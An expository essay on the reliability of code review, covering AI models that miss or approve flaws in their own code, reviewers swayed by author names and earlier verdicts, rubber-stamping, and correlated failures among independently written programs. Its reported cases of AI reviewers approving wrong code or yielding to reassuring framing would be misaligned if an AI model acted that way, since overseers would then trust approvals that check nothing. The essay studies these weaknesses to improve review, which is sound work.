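For code review, however, the effect of problem difficulty, which Roytburg and colleagues subtract, matters more than the favouritism that remains. Before the subtraction, the judges preferred their own wrong programs to correct ones about a third of the time. Even if most of those errors come from the difficulty of the problem and not from favouritism, the judge still approves the wrong program.

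### Errors the writer cannot see

Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, asked each model to look for security vulnerabilities in code it had written. In each of the 89 programs, an automated solver had found an input that triggers a flaw. Many of these flaws were overflows like the one in the `malloc` example. The models flagged 70 of the 89 programs, or 79%. Mistral Large flagged all 17 of its own vulnerable programs, while GPT-4o flagged 12 of 18.

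The models had therefore known about most of the precautions they left out. A review can catch such errors even when the same model wrote the code, because the instruction to look for vulnerabilities prompts it to consider those precautions. A similar instruction also helped the human reviewers that Braz and colleagues studied.

The other 19 programs may contain errors that the model that wrote them cannot see, but the experiment can't confirm this. Blain and Noiseux, who founded the company behind the tool that found the flaws, did not have each model review the other models' programs, so those 19 flaws may have been hard for every model to find. The researchers also report no self-reviews of safe programs, so some of the 70 successes may have come from models that report flaws in almost any program.

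*Coding Triangle* (2025) has a similar gap. When models judged test cases they had written, most of their mistakes were accepting wrong ones. They did well on the official test cases, but those were all correct, so the models had no chance to accept a wrong test written by someone else.

The strongest evidence comes from outside programming. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 models on nine sets of problems in mathematics, logic and factual knowledge. One model solved a problem, and either the same model or another then judged whether the answer was correct. The researchers measured how much the judgement would improve the results if the solver kept trying until the judge accepted an answer:

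verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all the solver's answers that are correct

Suppose a model solves 60% of problems, and a judge accepts 90% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the judge accepts 54 correct and 12 wrong ones, so 82% of the accepted answers are correct, a gain of 22 percentage points over the model's original 60%. If the judge accepts 70% of the wrong answers instead, only 66% of the accepted answers are correct, and the gain falls to six points.

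Models gained least when they judged their own answers and most when a model from another family judged them. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers. Across families, judges accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own.

Lu and colleagues suggest why stronger models gain so little from checking themselves. Newer reasoning models often check their work while they solve a problem, so the errors that remain are ones they have already missed once. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the answers from Qwen3 models and 73% of those from DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

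These results don't depend on self-attribution bias, because the judge received the problem and the answer as material to assess, not as its own previous message. However, they don't fully separate an inability to spot errors from a preference for familiar answers. A judge might accept a wrong answer because it shares the mistaken belief behind it, or because the reasoning looks right to it. The results also don't show that code behaves like mathematics, where a judge can sometimes check a whole answer knowing only the problem.

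### What each remedy can remove

Reviewing code in a fresh session removes whatever self-attribution bias comes from the model seeing the code in its own earlier turns. This is easy to do, but it may improve the review only slightly overall. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared a model's reviews in the same session and in a new one, and found F1 scores of 27.1% and 28.6% respectively, a difference that was not significant. A fresh session does not reduce the other two effects, because the model has the same preferences and knowledge gaps in every conversation.

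Normalizing code style removes much or all of the self-preference that comes from surface features. This matters mainly when a model chooses between competing solutions, and less when it reviews a single change. Normalizing can also make review harder by removing comments and names that tell the reviewer what the code is for, or by hiding misleading ones, which are themselves evolvability defects. A team could let the model judge correctness on a normalized copy and readability on the original.

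Neither remedy helps with an error that the model can't recognize. A model that seems unable to recognize an error may do so when given a more specific instruction or a failed test. If it still can't, catching the error takes a reviewer with different knowledge, which could be a person, a tool or another model that doesn't share the error. Such a reviewer may still miss it. Blain and Noiseux also ran six standard code-analysis tools on 90 programs with proven vulnerabilities, and the tools together flagged only two.

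A team can estimate how much each effect contributes in its own work. It collects wrong patches that a model approved in the session where it wrote them, then has the model judge them again in a fresh session, and once more with the style normalized. Suppose the model rejects 30 of 100 such patches in the fresh session and five more after normalization. A different reviewer then judges the other 65, and the number it rejects shows how many of the remaining errors only the model that wrote them missed. The team also needs to run correct patches through the same steps, since a reviewer that simply objects more often would appear to improve too. It should repeat the original review a few times as well, because a model may reject some of the 100 patches on a second look under the same conditions.

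## When approval becomes a formality

A reviewer with no attachment to the code may still rubber-stamp it, which means approving it without an examination that could have found defects. Approving a change unread is rubber-stamping even if the code turns out to be perfect, but missing a subtle bug in a careful review is not.

Review tools record who approved a change and when, but not whether that person read it, so researchers have to look for indirect signs. McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014), in *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, counted changes approved only by the person who wrote them, changes that no other team member had commented on, and changes approved too fast for a proper reading. They classed a review as too fast if it exceeded 200 lines an hour, measured from the upload of the change to its approval. A 100-line change approved 20 minutes after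 upload counts as hasty. This method misses some hasty reviews, because a reviewer could leave the same change for two days, skim it in a minute and still be under the limit.

Approval without comments is a weak sign too. Doğan and Tüzün (2022), in *Towards a taxonomy of code review smells*, asked 32 experienced practitioners about bad review habits, including approving a change with "looks good to me" without paying real attention. Most agreed that this was bad but doubted that anyone could detect it reliably. One said they sometimes find nothing wrong with a change and approve it immediately. The researchers left this habit out of their counts.

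Doğan and Tüzün found that nobody except the writer had reviewed 35% of 226,292 merged changes from eight open-source projects. Almost 7% of the changes were longer than 500 lines, the most that 28 of the 32 practitioners would accept. The share without review by someone else ranged from 4% in Qt, which forbids developers to approve their own changes, to 60% in LibreOffice, which allows core developers to do so. Doğan and Tüzün also found at least one bad practice in 72% of reviews, but that figure includes slow reviews and missing descriptions, so it doesn't measure how often reviewers rubber-stamp changes.

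Reviewers may also give up on very large changes. Long exchanges between writer and reviewer became more common as changes grew to 1,000 lines, but in five of the eight projects they became less common beyond that. Doğan and Tüzün suggest problems are harder to find in very large changes. Some of these changes may also be bulk imports that nobody expects to read line by line.

The most direct estimate comes from researchers who read both the reviews and the code. Chouchen, Ouni and colleagues examined 100 randomly chosen OpenStack reviews for *Anti-patterns in Modern Code Review*, with three people judging each one. They found low participation in 32 reviews, meaning few or short comments, a slow response or no other reviewer. They called 14 reviews shallow, because the comments covered only trivia such as variable names or because a complex change received no comments on its code. With a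 sample this small, the true share of shallow reviews could be anywhere from about 9% to 22%. Some of these reviewers may also have read the code carefully and found only trivial problems.

None of these signs would identify an AI reviewer that rubber-stamps changes. A model that reviews a 100-line change in ten minutes works at 600 lines an hour, and it can write a long comment on code it has misjudged. A team has to test the model on changes already known to be good or bad. If the model approves the bad ones as often as the good ones, its approval is a formality.

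### The Mozilla study

In *Investigating Code Review Quality*, Kononenko, Baysal and colleagues tested whether busy or inexperienced reviewers miss more bugs. They studied changes to Mozilla's main code, which includes Firefox, over the year starting in January 2013. Mozilla required at least one reviewer for every change, normally someone responsible for that part of the code. Changes to core infrastructure also needed a "super review" by one of 30 senior developers. The researchers matched each change to its bug report and review, and counted the other requests waiting for the reviewer at the time. After they removed the largest 5% of changes, 28,127 reviews remained.

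They then used the SZZ algorithm to trace later bug fixes back to earlier changes. By this measure, in 15,188 reviews (54%), reviewers had approved a change that introduced a bug. The share was almost the same in the three largest modules.

The 54% is probably too high. Mozilla's developers also used the bug tracker for new features and documentation, and the researchers couldn't separate these from repairs, so they treated every change with a bug number as a bug fix. Suppose one developer adds a menu in March, and another receives a request in June to extend it. If the second developer rewrites some of the March lines, SZZ marks the March change as faulty, although nothing was wrong with it.

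A newer study, *Group versus Individual Review Requests* (Kucera, Feitosa and colleagues, 2026), found a lower figure. Mozilla's own records showed that 25.6% of 66,318 Firefox changes had broken a feature that used to work. This definition is narrower, since a new feature can have a bug without breaking an old one, and some recent faults may not have surfaced yet. But the figure is probably a better guide to how often a reviewed change breaks something.

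Kononenko and colleagues estimated how the chance that a review had missed a bug varied with the change and the people involved. They took logarithms of most counts, so a difference between two reviews has this effect:

difference in the chance = coefficient × ln((larger count + 1) / (smaller count + 1))

The table applies their coefficients for Mozilla as a whole to some example differences, assuming natural logarithms.

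| Difference between two otherwise similar reviews | Effect on the chance of a missed bug |
|---|---|
| The change has 340 lines instead of 34 | +23 percentage points |
| The reviewer has ten requests waiting instead of none | +4 |
| The reviewer has done 1,000 reviews instead of ten | −6 |
| Five developers join the discussion instead of two | −9 |
| The change also gets a super review | −14 |

Longer queues were associated with more missed bugs in all the modules studied. The effect was larger in Firefox for Android, where ten waiting requests would add about 11 points. The size of the code change mattered far more, but this doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers skimmed large changes, since those probably contain more bugs to begin with.

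The result for experience seems to contradict the Chromium OS study, where people who had done more reviews were slightly worse at catching security defects. But Kononenko and colleagues dropped experience with the specific module from most of their models, in two cases because it overlapped too much with other measures. General experience may therefore partly reflect knowledge of the code, which also helped reviewers in the Chromium OS study.

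Together, these factors explained only 12 to 17% of the variation, after correcting for the number of variables (adjusted R² of 0.12 to 0.17). A manager could not use queue length and experience to pick out the reviews where the reviewer had missed something.

### Reviews that happen but may not count

McIntosh and colleagues studied whether components with lax reviewing had more defects after release. They examined two releases of Qt and one each of VTK, a 3D graphics toolkit, and ITK, a medical image analysis toolkit. They treated each directory of code as a component and counted a defect as post-release if developers fixed it in the six months after release.

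A higher share of reviewed changes was associated with fewer defects, but the link was significant in only two of the four releases. In Qt 5.0, 18% of the components whose changes were all reviewed had a post-release defect, compared with 23% of the others. *A Study of the Quality-Impacting Practices of Modern Code Review*, by Shimagaki, Kamei and colleagues, cites Bavota and Russo's stronger finding that unreviewed code was twice as likely to introduce defects.

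McIntosh and colleagues then looked only at fully reviewed components to see whether the quality of the review mattered. VTK had too few, so this part covers three releases. In all three, components with more undiscussed changes had more defects. Self-approval was a significant factor only in Qt 5.0, and hasty review only in Qt 5.1.

The study's best-known figure is that lax review participation is associated with up to five additional defects per component. This applies to an extreme case, a Qt 5.0 component in which at least 84% of the changes were approved only by the people who wrote them. The researchers also rounded every positive prediction up to the next whole number, so a predicted 0.1 defects became one. And a lack of discussion may be a sign that developers were neglecting a component rather than a cause of its defects. In several components that kept Qt compatible with its previous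 version, over 90% of changes had no discussion, perhaps because developers had turned to newer features.

Shimagaki and colleagues repeated the analysis at Sony Mobile on a smartphone system with about 1,000 writers and 20,000 changes. Self-approval, haste and lack of discussion did not help to explain which components had defects. Interviews suggested two reasons. Developers reviewed urgent repairs first, so the time to approval depended mainly on priority, and they often discussed code in person, which left no record in the review tool.

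Two other measures did help predict defects. Components had more defects when more of their changes had been tested only by the writer. Each such change raised the odds of a defect by about 2%, so 35 of them would double the odds. Four of the five teams that discussed this practice admitted that writers who test their own changes may be biased, but it was difficult to find a colleague with the right expertise and equipment.

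Components also had fewer defects when writers revised their changes more before approval. This fits the idea that real review leads to code changes, though many revisions came before any reviewer had commented. However, *Analyzing the impact of process smells in code review*, which covers 244,903 pull requests from four open-source projects, reports that long exchanges between writer and reviewer were associated with more reopened bugs. A difficult change may need many revisions and still contain a bug.

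### Workload, deference and shared responsibility

A reviewer who is tired or short of time may approve a change without proper scrutiny. The queue lengths at Mozilla are the best evidence for this, although the effect was small and busy reviewers may also handle the hardest code. Doğan and Tüzün add that some organizations don't let people refuse a review request. Someone who is too busy or doesn't know the code has little choice but to approve it or keep the writer waiting.

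Another cause is deference to the writer or to someone who has already approved the code. Senior Mozilla developers told Kucera and colleagues that trust in the writer makes a review easier and faster, and that they check volunteers' changes more rigorously than those of staff. Staff changes broke features somewhat more often. The developers attributed this to staff doing more complex work under tighter deadlines, so it is weak evidence that trust caused the difference.

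Sony's treatment of outside code is an example of relying on an earlier approval. About 30% of the components in its phone system came from outside projects such as Android. When Sony's engineers merged updates to these components, they checked carefully for conflicts with their own code but often overlooked outside changes that merged cleanly. Components with more of this outside code had more defects. One project manager warned colleagues not to rely on approvals from another organization, because its tests and criteria differed from Sony's. Engineers' unfamiliarity with the code could also explain the extra defects, since nearly all the senior engineers surveyed agreed that outside code took more effort to understand and repair.

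A second approval can still be meaningful. At Mozilla, super reviews were associated with fewer missed bugs, even though they covered core code, where mistakes might be more likely. The super reviewer was a recognized expert with a distinct responsibility.

Finally, reviewers may each assume that someone else will look closely, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. At Mozilla, reviewers missed more bugs when more people were on a bug's mailing list, but fewer when more people joined the discussion. This fits the idea that spectators make everyone feel less responsible. But people also join the list for bugs that worry them, and those may be harder to fix. The extra vulnerabilities in Chromium files with many reviewers are hard to interpret for a similar reason.

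Kucera and colleagues offer a more direct test. Mozilla's developers can ask a particular person for a review, or ask a group and let any member take it. Group requests took about as long as individual ones, and the odds that the change would break a feature were 30% lower. A change with a 25% risk under an individual request would have a risk of about 19% under a group request. If people left work to each other, group requests should have waited longer or received worse reviews.

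Both kinds of request led to an average of 1.16 completed reviews, so the groups did not supply more reviewers. The person who volunteers may be better suited to the change than the one the writer would have picked. Teams also differ in how much they use group requests, and some may have fewer regressions for other reasons. Still, the result counts against the idea that a shared request is enough to make reviewers careless. One person still has to take the review, and everyone can see who it was.

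The effect of workload should mostly disappear for AI reviewers, but a team can create a similar problem by limiting how much work the model does on each change. Shen and colleagues found that Opus 5.5 accepted more wrong changes at its lowest effort setting.

Deference is more likely to carry over to AI reviewers, since a model's prompt often includes the writer's name, the result of earlier checks and a description of what the review is for. Diffusion of responsibility is harder to predict. A model might examine code less carefully if told that five others will check it too, but the evidence for this effect in humans is mixed.

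### Names, earlier verdicts and wording

In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested deference in eight models by asking them whether pieces of code were safe or vulnerable and changing only the text around the code. The C and C++ set contained 435 vulnerable samples and 435 harmless counterparts, while the Java and Python sets contained only vulnerable code, 2,212 samples in all.

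Each model first judged the code with a neutral instruction. The researchers then added a reassuring or an alarming detail of one of three kinds:

- The author label attributed the code to a senior security engineer or a new junior developer. Another version contrasted a long-time contributor with a first-time one.
- The prior verdict stated that an automated analysis had marked the code safe or vulnerable, or that the code had passed or failed earlier checks.
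- The task framing emphasized either the benefit of recognizing safe code or the cost of missing vulnerable code. In another version, the model had to verify that the code followed security guidelines, or find violations of them.

The researchers measured how far recall moved between the reassuring and alarming versions, relative to recall with the neutral instruction:

relative gap = |recall with alarming text − recall with reassuring text| / recall with neutral text

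If recall is 60% with neutral text, 45% with reassuring text and 65% with alarming text, the relative gap is 20/60, or 33%. The average gap across models, languages and versions was 33.2% for task framing, 23.5% for prior verdicts and 18.4% for author labels. These percentages measure the difference in recall relative to neutral recall, not the share of verdicts that changed.

The averages hide large differences between models. The table gives the gap in percentage points for the first version of each test on C and C++ code. A negative number means the model found more vulnerabilities with the reassuring text.

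| Model | Author label | Prior verdict | Task framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13 | 9 | 36 |
| Llama 3.3 | 18 | 41 | 35 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 17 | 25 | 20 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 22 | 28 | 26 |
| Mistral Small 3 | 24 | −9 | 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | −4 | −9 | 21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1 | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 4 | 20 |

The five open-weight models (the top five rows) all found fewer vulnerabilities in code attributed to the senior engineer. In four of them, the senior engineer's name lowered recall by 7 to 17 points from neutral, whereas the junior developer's name raised it by at most 7. So these models were mostly more lenient with the senior engineer rather than stricter with the junior developer. GPT-5.2 found more vulnerabilities in code attributed to the senior engineer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 seemed unaffected on average, but individual verdicts changed in both directions.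 It missed 12 vulnerabilities only when the code was attributed to the senior engineer and 15 only when it was attributed to the junior developer.

A prior verdict in the prompt is the closest equivalent to an earlier approval. Recall fell by 18 points in Qwen3 Coder and 12 points in Claude Sonnet 4.6 when the prompt said that an analysis had marked the code safe. The drops were 5 and 2 points when the prompt said only that the code had passed earlier checks. An explicit "vulnerable" verdict pushed GPT-5.2 in the opposite direction, lowering its recall by 9 points compared with the neutral instruction.

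The added text changed how often the models objected, but did not make them better at distinguishing vulnerable code from safe code. False alarms rose and fell almost exactly as much as recall, and precision stayed between 0.49 and 0.55. The models also sometimes flagged vulnerable code for the wrong reason. In one comparison, GPT-5.2 changed nine verdicts from safe to vulnerable but correctly identified the vulnerability in only two.

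That differs from the human experiment by Braz and colleagues, where telling people to look for security issues greatly improved detection. Those participants had to find the flaw itself, while Shahriar and colleagues counted any verdict of "vulnerable" on vulnerable code as a success. Telling the models to look for violations raised their recall by 16 points over the neutral condition, but it is unclear how much of that gain came from finding real flaws.

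A precision of about 0.5 is no better than random guessing here, because half of the C and C++ samples were vulnerable. With a recall of 70% and a precision of 0.52, for example, a model would also flag 65% of the harmless samples. It isn't surprising that a name or an earlier verdict sways a model that can hardly tell vulnerable code from harmless code. The effects might be smaller in ordinary reviews, where an agent can open other files and run tests.

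The results for different kinds of flaw support this. Author labels changed recall by an average of 17 points for flaws a reviewer has to reason about, such as division by zero, but by 9 points for flaws with a recognizable pattern. Prior verdicts changed it by an average of 17 and 10 points, respectively. The exception was framing that stressed the benefit of recognizing safe code, which lowered recall about equally for both kinds.

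A reviewer could reasonably take an earlier approval into account, since code that passed a reliable check is less likely to be faulty. But this defeats part of the purpose of a second review, which is to catch defects the first one missed. Suppose two reviewers each catch 60% of defects and their misses are unrelated. Together they catch 84%. If knowing that the first reviewer approved the code lowers the second reviewer's recall to 48%, they catch only 79%.

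### People who approve after an AI reviewer

In many teams a person still gives the final approval after an AI reviewer has commented. A developer quoted in *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) worried that reviewers would ignore problems the bot hadn't mentioned, because "the bot would have written it". This would be another case of a second approver deferring to the first, with a person deferring to an AI.

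The closest test is an experiment in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), which recorded over 50 hours of work by 29 professional developers. They reviewed programs either from scratch or starting from a language model's review. The developers considered most of the model's points valid. Those who had its review concentrated on the places it mentioned instead of searching the rest of the code. They reported more low-severity problems than developers without the review, but no more high-severity ones. According to Yang and colleagues, who cite the experiment, the automated review also did not save time or make people more confident.

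So the developers searched less widely, but the experiment did not show that they missed more serious problems than people working alone. The model may have helped them find enough serious defects to make up for others they overlooked, or the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference. It also did not test an AI review that finds nothing. A clean report may suggest that there is no need to read the code, whereas a list of problems at least gives a person somewhere to start.

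This affects how much protection a team gets from using both human and model reviewers. On the bugs that Yang and colleagues collected, people and Claude Opus 5 together would catch about 82%, but those people reviewed the code without seeing the model's report. If they had checked only the problems the model reported, the combined total could be no higher than the model's 72%.

Evidence from everyday work mostly concerns AI-written code, which an AI reviewer may or may not have already checked. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) follows 400 people over 11,429 reviews of pull requests from AI agents. As they gained experience with agents' code, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

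The paper attributes this to habituation under a growing workload. Reviews took 3.5 times as long to complete. Changes may have waited longer and then got a shorter look, but these records don't show how long anyone spent reading. More favourably, reviewers may have learned which tasks the agents do well, or stopped commenting on things that didn't matter. The typical change stayed about the same size, but its quality may have changed. To tell justified trust from rubber-stamping, researchers would need to know how many defects got through as the approval rate rose.

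It is often unclear whether a person examined the code. According to *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, pull requests from AI agents frequently have no recorded review. The recorded reviews come mostly from other agents or from a mix of agents and people. Many of the human comments give an agent instructions instead of assessing the code.

Over a longer period, people's ability to review could also change. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) builds a theory from practitioners' views. Some expect that people will review less thoroughly when AI produces more code and checks it too, and will then lose the practice they need to catch subtle bugs. Others think working with an AI reviewer improves people's skills. These are opinions, and measuring the effect would take years.

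A shorter experiment could answer the more immediate question of whether an AI's approval makes developers review less carefully. Researchers could give developers the same mixture of sound and defective changes, with either no AI review, an AI review that reports no problems, or one that reports only a trivial problem. The defects would be ones the AI reviewer had actually missed. If developers catch fewer of them after a clean report than with no report, then it does.

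## Why separate reviewers miss the same defects

A second reviewer helps less if it tends to miss the same defects as the first. N-version programming, a method for building reliable software first proposed in 1978, assumes that working separately prevents this overlap. Several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority result. By the mid-1980s, Airbus used two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310, and Swedish State Railways used two to control signals around Gothenburg, with the signals turning red if the programs disagreed.

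Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. The program in their experiment had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. It checked 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius, and combined the results. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a version in Pascal and were told not to discuss it with one another. The researchers accepted a version only after it passed 200 random tests. They used different tests for each version because a common set might have removed shared faults from all of them.

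The researchers then ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program. Six programs never failed, and even the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same test about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). This actually happened on 1,255 tests, including two on which eight programs failed.

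The common faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all appeared at both universities, so a shared teacher or classroom doesn't explain them. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the same result in exact arithmetic but not with limited precision. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by testing whether the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of the two cases.

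About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. Alternatively, people may also make many unusual mistakes, but compilers and tests remove those first. If so, because writers usually test a change before they submit it, the defects left for a code reviewer would be disproportionately the ones that other people also make.

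The experiment covered one small program, and most of the students had less than a year of work experience, although the most experienced real-time programmer also made several of the shared mistakes. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Extra versions can still improve reliability. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that groups of three voting programs from the experiment were on average ten times as reliable as single programs, although some groups were less reliable than some single programs.

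### Why working separately is not enough

Programs can fail on the same inputs even if their writers have nothing in common. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) proves that this happens whenever some inputs are harder to handle than others. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) applies the same mathematics to people looking for faults in a single program, which is much closer to code review.

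Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen reviewer of a certain kind misses defect x. The "kind" could be Java developers with five years' experience, or one model that a team runs several times. An obvious defect might have a θ of 0.05 and an obscure one 0.9. If two reviewers of this kind work separately, the first one's result on a particular defect has no influence on the second one's, so both miss it with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all the defects gives the share that both miss:

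both miss = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Here E is the average over the defects, and Var is the variance, which measures how much θ differs between defects. Assuming independence gives (E[θ])² alone. Variance is never negative, so two reviewers of the same kind can't do better than that, and they match it only if every defect is equally hard to find.

The reason is that a miss is evidence about the defect. If the first reviewer missed it, it is probably one of the harder ones, and the second reviewer is then more likely than usual to miss it:

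chance that the second reviewer misses what the first missed = E[θ] + Var(θ) / E[θ]

A model that gives the same verdict on every run is the extreme case. Its θ is either 0 or 1 for each defect, so θ² equals θ, and a second run catches nothing the first missed. Some real models come close. In Mahmud's hardware experiment, five answers from one model were nearly always identical.

Variation in how hard defects are to find matters more, relative to the number of misses, when reviewers are good. Suppose two reviewers each catch half of a rare kind of defect that makes up 2% of the total, and catch all other defects. Each reviewer misses 1% of all defects. If their misses were independent, both would miss 1 defect in 10,000, but they will actually both miss 50 in 10,000 (2% × 0.5²). This dependence also makes it hard to use the overlap between two reviewers' reports to estimate how many defects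 remain.

### Adding a different kind of reviewer

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the result to programs written by different methods. For reviewers of two kinds, A and B, the formula becomes:

both miss = E[θA θB] = E[θA] E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the defects that are hard for A tend to be hard for B too, zero if there is no such relation, and negative if each reviewer tends to catch what the other misses. The pair does as well as independence predicts when Cov is zero, and better when it is negative.

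Suppose there are four equally common classes of defect and three model families. The table's first three columns of numbers show how often a reviewer from each family misses each class of defect, and the other columns show how often both reviewers in a pair miss it.

| Defect class | A | B | C | A and A | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
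| 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.255 | 0.16 | 0.28 |

A reviewer from family A misses 40% of defects. If two A reviewers' misses were independent, both would miss 16% of defects, but they both miss 25.5%. The second reviewer misses 64% of what the first missed because most of those defects are in classes 3 and 4, which family A reviewers often miss. A reviewer from family B also misses 40% of defects, but only 16% are missed by both an A reviewer and a B reviewer, because B's misses are independent of A's.

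C's misses are also unrelated to A's, but A and C together miss 28% of defects, more than two A reviewers would, because C misses so many on its own. In this example, a reviewer whose misses are unrelated to A's is a better partner than a second A only if it misses fewer than about 64% of defects. Not every team needs to mix families. Two B reviewers together would miss 16.5%, so a team that already uses B would gain almost nothing by adding A instead of another B. The best partner for A would be a reviewer with the opposite strengths and weaknesses. If it missed the four classes at rates of 0.8, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1, it would miss 40% of defects alone but only 7% together with A.

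The example treats all four classes as equally common, but the writer determines which defects the code contains. Suppose the writer belongs to family A and makes 80% of its mistakes in classes 3 and 4, split evenly between them, because it understands those classes badly. An A reviewer then misses 58% of the defects and a B reviewer still misses 40%, although both would have 60% recall on a general benchmark. So even a single reviewer from the writer's family may perform worse than its test results suggest when the two share a weakness.

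Reviewers from different model families can still miss the same defect if the diff omits a fact they need or the specification is wrong or ambiguous. Shape of Code notes that people often suggest a shared specification as a cause of mistakes common to several versions in N-version programming, but its author knows of no published study of how much it contributes.

The formulas also assume that a single objection is enough to stop a change. Under majority voting, mixing different reviewers can make detection worse. Suppose there are three equally common classes of defect, and each of three reviewers catches a different class and misses the other two. They catch every defect if one objection is enough. A majority vote lets every defect through, because each gets two approvals and one objection, even though any of the reviewers alone would have caught a third of them. However, majority voting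 also outvotes false alarms, which add up when any reviewer can stop a change.

### Reading code and testing it

The study by Littlewood and colleagues includes data on human reviewers using different methods. The data come from an earlier experiment in which 27 computer science students learned to check railway signalling programs by reading the code and 36 learned to check them by running tests. Each of two programs contained eight planted faults, taken from faults found at signalling contractors. Either method could in principle reveal any of them.

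The researchers calculated how many faults pairs of students would miss from the share of each group that had missed each fault:

| Pair | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two code readers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One of each | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One of each, if misses were unrelated | 19.4% | 21.7% |

Pairing a code reader with a tester worked best on both programs, even though testers alone missed more faults than code readers. On the second program, the mixed pair also did better than it would have if the two methods missed faults independently. One fault was missed by 81% of the code readers but only 28% of the testers, and another by 94% of the testers but only 15% of the readers. Each program had just eight faults, so a few of them could easily determine whether the covariance between the two methods' miss rates is positive or negative. On the first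 program the covariance was slightly positive, and mixing still helped.

The two groups in this experiment came from the same student population but differed in their training and method. An AI reviewer that writes and runs tests may therefore complement one that only reads the code, even if both use the same model. The experiment can't confirm this for models, because a model may make the same mistake about what the code should do whether it tests the code or only reads it.

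Teams that measure miss rates by broad class of defect can underestimate how many defects two similar reviewers will both miss. When Littlewood and colleagues sorted the faults into two classes and used only the class averages, the estimate for two code readers fell from 24.4% to 20.7% across both programs, because some faults within a class were much harder to find than others. The estimate for a mixed pair hardly changed. If difficulty also varied within the classes in the four-class example above, two A reviewers would miss more than 25.5%.

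### Programs written by AI agents

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents in place of students. The researchers combined five agent tools with 23 models from several developers, and asked each combination to write the interceptor program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those never failed on a million random inputs.

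Two or more programs failed on the same 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Most of these failures came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, so a program has to find the smallest circle that contains them. Many programs instead found the circle that passes through all three points. When the points lie almost on a line, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains them, whose diameter is the distance between the outer two points.

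The mistake occurred in all three languages and with several agent tools. The 21 programs that failed at least once form 210 pairs, and in 121 of these (58%) both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. This was true of 65% of pairs that used the same agent tool and 55% of pairs that used different tools. Switching tools therefore made fairly little difference, even though most of the tools ran different developers' models. Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification in their introduction, but in their detailed analysis they class the circle mistake as an implementation error. The agents apparently shared a wrong idea of how to solve a problem that the specification stated clearly enough.

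Coincident failures among the agents' programs were 3.7 times as common as independence predicts, compared with about ten times for the students' programs in 1986. The lower ratio doesn't show that agents are more independent than students, because an input counts once whether two programs fail on it or fifteen. The ratio therefore doesn't reflect how many programs had the circle mistake.

Majority voting still helped. Across all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, the average was 131 failures per group, compared with 387 per single program. Much of this improvement comes from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average for single programs would have been about 173. Of the groups, 68% never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. A group can correct a mistake that only one member makes, but when two of the three programs had the circle mistake, they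 outvoted the one that got it right.

The experiment covers one specification, and each combination of tool, model and language produced only one program. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used 224 programming contest problems and 12 models, though not the largest available. They had the models write solutions in five languages, using three kinds of prompt, and kept only the solutions that passed three basic tests.

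If one program fails 6 of 30 tests and another fails 5, they would share one failure on average by chance. About 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than chance predicts on ordinary inputs. On boundary cases, such as the largest permitted input, 72% did. The researchers then measured how much of the possible benefit of voting was lost as a result:

redundancy effectiveness = (reliability with voting − average reliability of one program) / (reliability expected if failures were independent − average reliability of one program)

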